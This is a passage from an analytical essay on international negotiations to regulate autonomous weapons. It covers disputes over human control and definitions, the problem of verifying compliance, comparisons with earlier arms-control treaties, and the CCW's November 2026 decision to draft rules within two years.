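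In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty that would ensure human control over the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Brazil and Chile also supported a ban. The two positions are compatible, because a treaty that requires human control prohibits every weapon that cannot meet the requirement. How much such a treaty differs from a ban depends on how much control it requires.

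Others looked for a line between weapons to prohibit and weapons to limit. Dominique Lambert, a philosopher at the University of Namur, told the GGE that states should prevent unpredictable systems that let people lose or conceal their responsibility. Lambert could accept autonomous weapons that operate within a safe, fixed space to protect people and do only what the responsible authorities have specified. Some delegations suggested separating weapons aimed at people from those aimed at objects, but the Irish delegation thought the distinction irrelevant. It is also hard to apply to objects such as tanks, most of which have people inside.

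France and Germany preferred a political declaration, which would commit governments publicly but not legally, followed by a code of conduct. The European Union, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland supported the idea in 2017. It appealed because reluctant military powers might accept a promise even if they would refuse a treaty. But the United States said at the same session that it did not support even a politically binding agreement. In 2019 France and Germany presented the guiding principles themselves as a declaration, a move that Article 36 (2019) criticised. Every state had already accepted the principles, so they gave governments little reason to change their plans.

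American and Australian officials objected that people could interpret "control" in different and even contradictory ways. The Americans preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of a Pentagon directive. But "appropriate" is no more exact than "meaningful", and armed forces already apply vague standards, such as the rule against excessive harm to civilians. The vagueness matters, however, when states ask at what stage a person must be in control. The GGE's chair listed stages from political direction and research through testing, deployment and use to assessment afterwards. If control during design and testing is enough, a weapon could choose and kill a person with nobody watching and still count as under human control, but many autonomous weapons would be unlawful if control must extend to each attack.

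Stephen Cave, CFI's executive director, came closest to this middle ground. In 2016 he told the magazine WIRED that autonomous weapons had advantages and that the world needed a global approach before an arms race began. That approach could be either a ban or a looser set of rules. In an interview with Armstrong (2017), in *AI*, Cave mentioned international regulation as one way societies could shape technology, but he did not apply this to weapons. None of the sources contains a position from the project itself on any of these proposals.

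The GGE worked by consensus, so a single government could block any wording. In August 2019 the American delegation insisted on removing "human control" as a standalone phrase from the final report, although most states had used the term throughout. Acheson also heard objections to it from Russia, the United Kingdom and France, even though the French defence minister had said earlier that year that France would not let a machine escape "any form of human control". The report referred instead to "human–machine interaction". The Americans said they would be open to discussing human control later. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) shows that the group was still working on a text about "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in 2025.

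## Where the positions part, and what past arms control shows

CFI's project set out to learn from the history of arms control but published no findings on it. No outside authority can force a state to keep a treaty, so governments rely mainly on reciprocity, with each keeping to the limits as long as it thinks the others are too. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers can back up their claims, arms control tends to succeed where there is a clear line between what is allowed and what is not. It is harder to sustain when many actors can get the technology, or when one state's cheating gives others a reason to cheat.

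The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| | Military value | Definition | Checks on compliance | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Low | Clear | None | No known large-scale use |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Moderate | Clear | Members' own reports | Large cuts, but major powers outside and some members leaving |
| Chemical weapons (1993) | Moderate | Clear, by purpose | Declarations and inspections | Declared stocks gone, some serious breaches |
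| Nuclear arms | Very high | Clear, countable | Satellites and inspections | Strong checks worked, but treaties have ended |
| Autonomous weapons | High | Possible but disputed | Weak for software, better for hardware | No treaty yet |

### Four earlier cases

The CCW's 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. According to a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog, the ban was a rare pre-emptive success, and governments had rejected the idea for almost a decade on the grounds that such weapons were science fiction. Armies kept their laser rangefinders because the protocol covers only weapons built to blind. It has no inspectors and has hardly needed them. Nonproliferation E-Learning's *Autonomy in weapons systems* points out that blinding lasers were a niche capability that states could give up without significant military disadvantage.

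Anti-personnel mines were more useful, since they protect a long border cheaply. The 1997 treaty defines them by what sets them off, so it bans a mine that explodes at a person's presence or touch but allows the same device if a soldier watches and fires it by hand. Members report on their own stocks and have destroyed tens of millions of mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave, citing the threat from Russia.

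The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention covers substances that factories also use for ordinary purposes, so it counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted use, in a quantity that fits that use. An international organisation inspects military sites and civilian plants. Nearly every state belongs, including the major powers, and by 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. But inspection did not stop Syria from lying about its chemical weapons and using them after it joined in 2013.

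Nuclear arms control shows that states will limit even weapons they value highly, if they can count them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports no known major failure of the strongest verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty, although weaker predecessors did fail. Even a treaty with good verification can collapse. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

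### How autonomous weapons compare

Autonomous weapons rate high on military value because they can react faster than a person, keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, and attack in numbers that no team of pilots could control. They rate below nuclear weapons because no state's survival depends on them yet.

Defining autonomous weapons is less of a problem than it seems, because the mine treaty already separates a device that a person fires from one that goes off by itself. That is close to the distinction diplomats want. The dispute is about how much of the targeting process a machine must carry out alone to count as autonomous, and whether to exempt older defensive systems.

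Checking compliance is the weak point in regulating autonomous weapons. Governments accepted rules on laser weapons without verification, but they had little interest in those weapons. They wanted missiles very much, and the limits they accepted on them were verified. Governments also place a high value on autonomous weapons, but compliance with limits on them would be hard to verify, and none of the four earlier cases offers a precedent for that combination.

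### Whether states can define the weapons

Britain's Ministry of Defence used to describe an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". UNA-UK noted that the ministry's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft repeated this wording while acknowledging that other countries used different definitions. No machine of the time came close to meeting the description, so ministers could say that Britain had no plans for autonomous weapons without giving anything up.

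In its 2018 report *AI in the UK*, a House of Lords committee criticised Britain's definition after comparing it with those of seven other states and the Holy See. The committee found that Britain set the highest threshold for calling a weapon autonomous. The American definition, for example, depends only on whether a weapon can select and engage its own targets. The committee asked for a new definition within eight months.

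The committee was right about Britain but overstated how much the other governments agreed. France counted a weapon as autonomous only if it had no link at all to the chain of command, and Italy only if it was entirely beyond human control. A drone that picks its own targets while its owner can still call it back would be autonomous under the American definition but not under the French one.

The UK Government replied that the ministry had "no plans to change the definition". A ministry paper from the same year was more flexible, treating autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on the task. The campaign group Article 36 welcomed this in *Shifting definitions* (2018), but advised Britain not to rush into a new definition before officials had worked out what human control an attack requires.

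Stuart Russell returned to the problem in June 2023, before a second Lords committee. According to the UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he said that Britain had "defined the empty set". Diplomats can usually narrow a ban by adding conditions, but they have nothing to narrow if no real weapon fits the initial definition. Russell also pointed out that if autonomous weapons could decide a war, Britain, by renouncing them while opposing a treaty, would be insisting on its enemies' right to use them against it.

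The second committee proposed separate definitions for "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, the UK Government (2024) declined to adopt any definition. It explained that people in the debate tend to treat an official definition as the first step towards a ban, which would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It also objected that a definition based on what a weapon could do might cover a system whose operators never let it act alone.

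This reply suggests that the difficulty was mostly political, since the government understood the proposed wording well enough to see where it might lead. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), a speaker complained that members had to guess at the government's approach because they had heard only that it used NATO's meaning of "autonomous".

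Breadth is still a problem, since definitions based on function also cover older defensive weapons. One witness told the Lords that such a definition would include even a mine, as a very rudimentary case, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Frank Sauer, a political scientist in Munich who belongs to a group that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, argued in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) that searching for a separate category of weapon was a mistake from the beginning. He preferred to break an attack into steps (finding, fixing, tracking, selecting and engaging a target) and ask which of them a machine performs without a person. States could then require human control over selecting and engaging targets, whatever the weapon.

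The GGE has moved in this direction. Its draft, known as the rolling text, describes the weapons it would cover, but leaves out software that recommends targets to people, such as Israel has reportedly used in Gaza, according to SIPRI. Delegations could test the draft on existing weapons, such as the Israeli Harpy, which circles until it detects a radar and then attacks it, and the Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles. If rival governments classified such weapons the same way, they could no longer give the lack of a definition as the reason there is no treaty.

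### Whether anyone can verify a rule about software

Almost any weapon could be given autonomous functions, and an inspector cannot tell from the outside how much it depends on a person, as Sauer stressed. The Cold War treaty on conventional forces in Europe worked by counting tanks and guns, but autonomous weapons may have no distinctive feature to count. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a similar contrast with nuclear verification, which relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. Reading the code would help only until the inspectors left, because the owner could then install a different version.

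Russell accepted this, and told the Lords that trying to contain the software was probably futile. He proposed to regulate the hardware instead:

- Human-piloted weapons would need a physical gap between the onboard computer and the circuit that fires, so that a software update alone could not make them autonomous.
- Inspectors would compare the number of weapons with the number of piloting stations. A factory that made 100,000 drones and 50 stations would have some explaining to do.
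- Governments would watch for the diversion of civilian products into mass production, as they do for the ingredients of chemical weapons.

These measures would make large-scale cheating harder. They would work less well against a workshop near the front that reconnects the circuit with a wire, although the workshop would have to do this to each weapon. They also suit cheap drones better than submarines or combat aircraft, since a state may want only a few dozen of those.

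Examining hardware is also not enough to verify compliance with a rule requiring meaningful human control. An inspector may confirm that a drone has a pilot and a firing button, but not that the pilot looks at the target before pressing the button. Armed forces could keep records of each strike, but they would be reluctant to show them to an enemy.

The history of nuclear arms control gives some reason for patience, since weak inspection systems came before strong ones. However, the "qualified optimism" in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* is about AI development that needs enormous computing power. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but the software that recognises a truck can run on a chip inside a drone. A practical trial would be more informative than further argument. One team could build drones to Russell's rules, another could try to convert a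 batch in secret, and inspectors could see how many of the converted drones they caught.

### Whether major powers will give up the advantage

Biological weapons provide the best historical argument that they might. Russell told the Lords that biologists had warned President Johnson against developing them. The biologists argued that a successful American programme would show others how to make cheap weapons of mass destruction, and that the United States would lose the most as a result. The United States later gave up its biological weapons.

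Russell thought the same reasoning applied to small autonomous weapons that target people, which might eventually cost as little as a landmine, about £6. He also warned against the "sole ownership fallacy", the assumption that only one's own side will have the weapons, since autonomous weapons keep soldiers out of danger only until the enemy gets such weapons too.

But biological weapons were of little use on a battlefield, while small drones have become extremely useful. Russell described human-piloted drones in Ukraine dropping grenades into trenches and directing artillery. An army that depends on such drones has reason to want ones that keep working when the radio link fails. The war has therefore raised the value of the weapons Russell most wanted to ban. His argument doesn't extend to autonomous submarines, which he treated as a separate question.

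It is unclear how far armies already use autonomous weapons. UN investigators reported in 2021 that drones including the Turkish Kargu had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, but did not establish that the drones had chosen their targets themselves. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* states that autonomous weapons cause casualties in Ukraine every day. However, activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in select instances but had not been widely rolled out. These accounts may differ partly because some drones follow a target by themselves after a pilot has picked it, and observers can disagree about whether to count them as autonomous.

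So far the evidence favours the sceptics. The British government said in 2024 that it needed freedom to develop defensive systems because its adversaries would not restrain themselves, and the United States, Russia and Israel still opposed binding rules in 2026. A terrorist attack with cheap autonomous drones might persuade these governments to change position, as might a reliable way to keep pilots connected to their drones despite jamming. A more modest sign of change would be a major power agreeing to limit weapons aimed at people while keeping those aimed at ships, missiles and aircraft.

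### Whether a treaty without them is worth having

Even if the United States and Russia rejected rules on autonomous weapons, the rules would help to stigmatise the weapons, according to the post on the ICRC blog. The history of mines offers some support for this. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty, yet for many years it almost entirely stopped using and exporting anti-personnel mines. Russell added that without a ban, companies would mass-produce autonomous weapons and sell them on the international arms market, much as they once did with mines.

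There are already signs of a stigma against autonomous weapons. The Kargu's original advertisements described it as capable of autonomous hits on human targets. When Russell mentioned this in Geneva in May 2023, the Turkish ambassador called the claim a slander and denied that the weapon had ever been autonomous. His objection suggests that the Turkish government saw something shameful in such a weapon.

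Older bans had mixed results. In 1868 a group of states renounced small explosive bullets, and in 1899 others built on that precedent to outlaw bullets that expand in the body. Governments also banned bombing from balloons in 1899, but only for five years. By 1907 aircraft looked promising, and most major powers did not renew the ban. Bombers destroyed whole cities in the Second World War, and detailed treaty protection for civilians against bombing came only in 1977. The early rules gave later lawyers something to build on but did little to protect people bombed in the meantime.

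Opponents of a partial treaty can also cite the countries leaving the mine treaty. These are mostly Russia's neighbours, and they concluded that they could not safely give up a weapon that Russia was using. The same could happen with autonomous weapons, leaving a treaty made up mainly of states that face no serious threat. The British government feared something worse, that adversaries would use legal instruments to restrain responsible states while ignoring the rules themselves.

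There are enough willing states to begin. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023, and another by 166 to 3 a year later. Russia voted against both. But those resolutions asked for reports and consultations, and a state can vote for a consultation without intending to sign a treaty. The value of a partial treaty would show in how states outside it behaved, especially whether they cut their exports or began to deny using the weapons.

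### The decision of November 2026

In late 2023 CCW members told the GGE to "formulate a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) urged states to build on the rolling text whatever forum or legal status they preferred, so that the work would not be lost if the talks moved elsewhere. Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of 2026.

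That year's CCW conference in Geneva ended early on Saturday 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. About 100 countries wanted those rules to be legally binding, but large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

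NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the compromise gives governments two years to develop rules, which could be binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that some would focus on its shortcomings. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

The delegates agreed to write rules before deciding whether the rules would be binding. A government may be more willing to discuss definitions and human control if the result does not yet bind it. But the consensus rule still applies, so any of the CCW's 128 members can block the text in 2028. States that want a treaty can wait for the major powers to agree or negotiate one outside the CCW, as opponents of landmines did in 1997.
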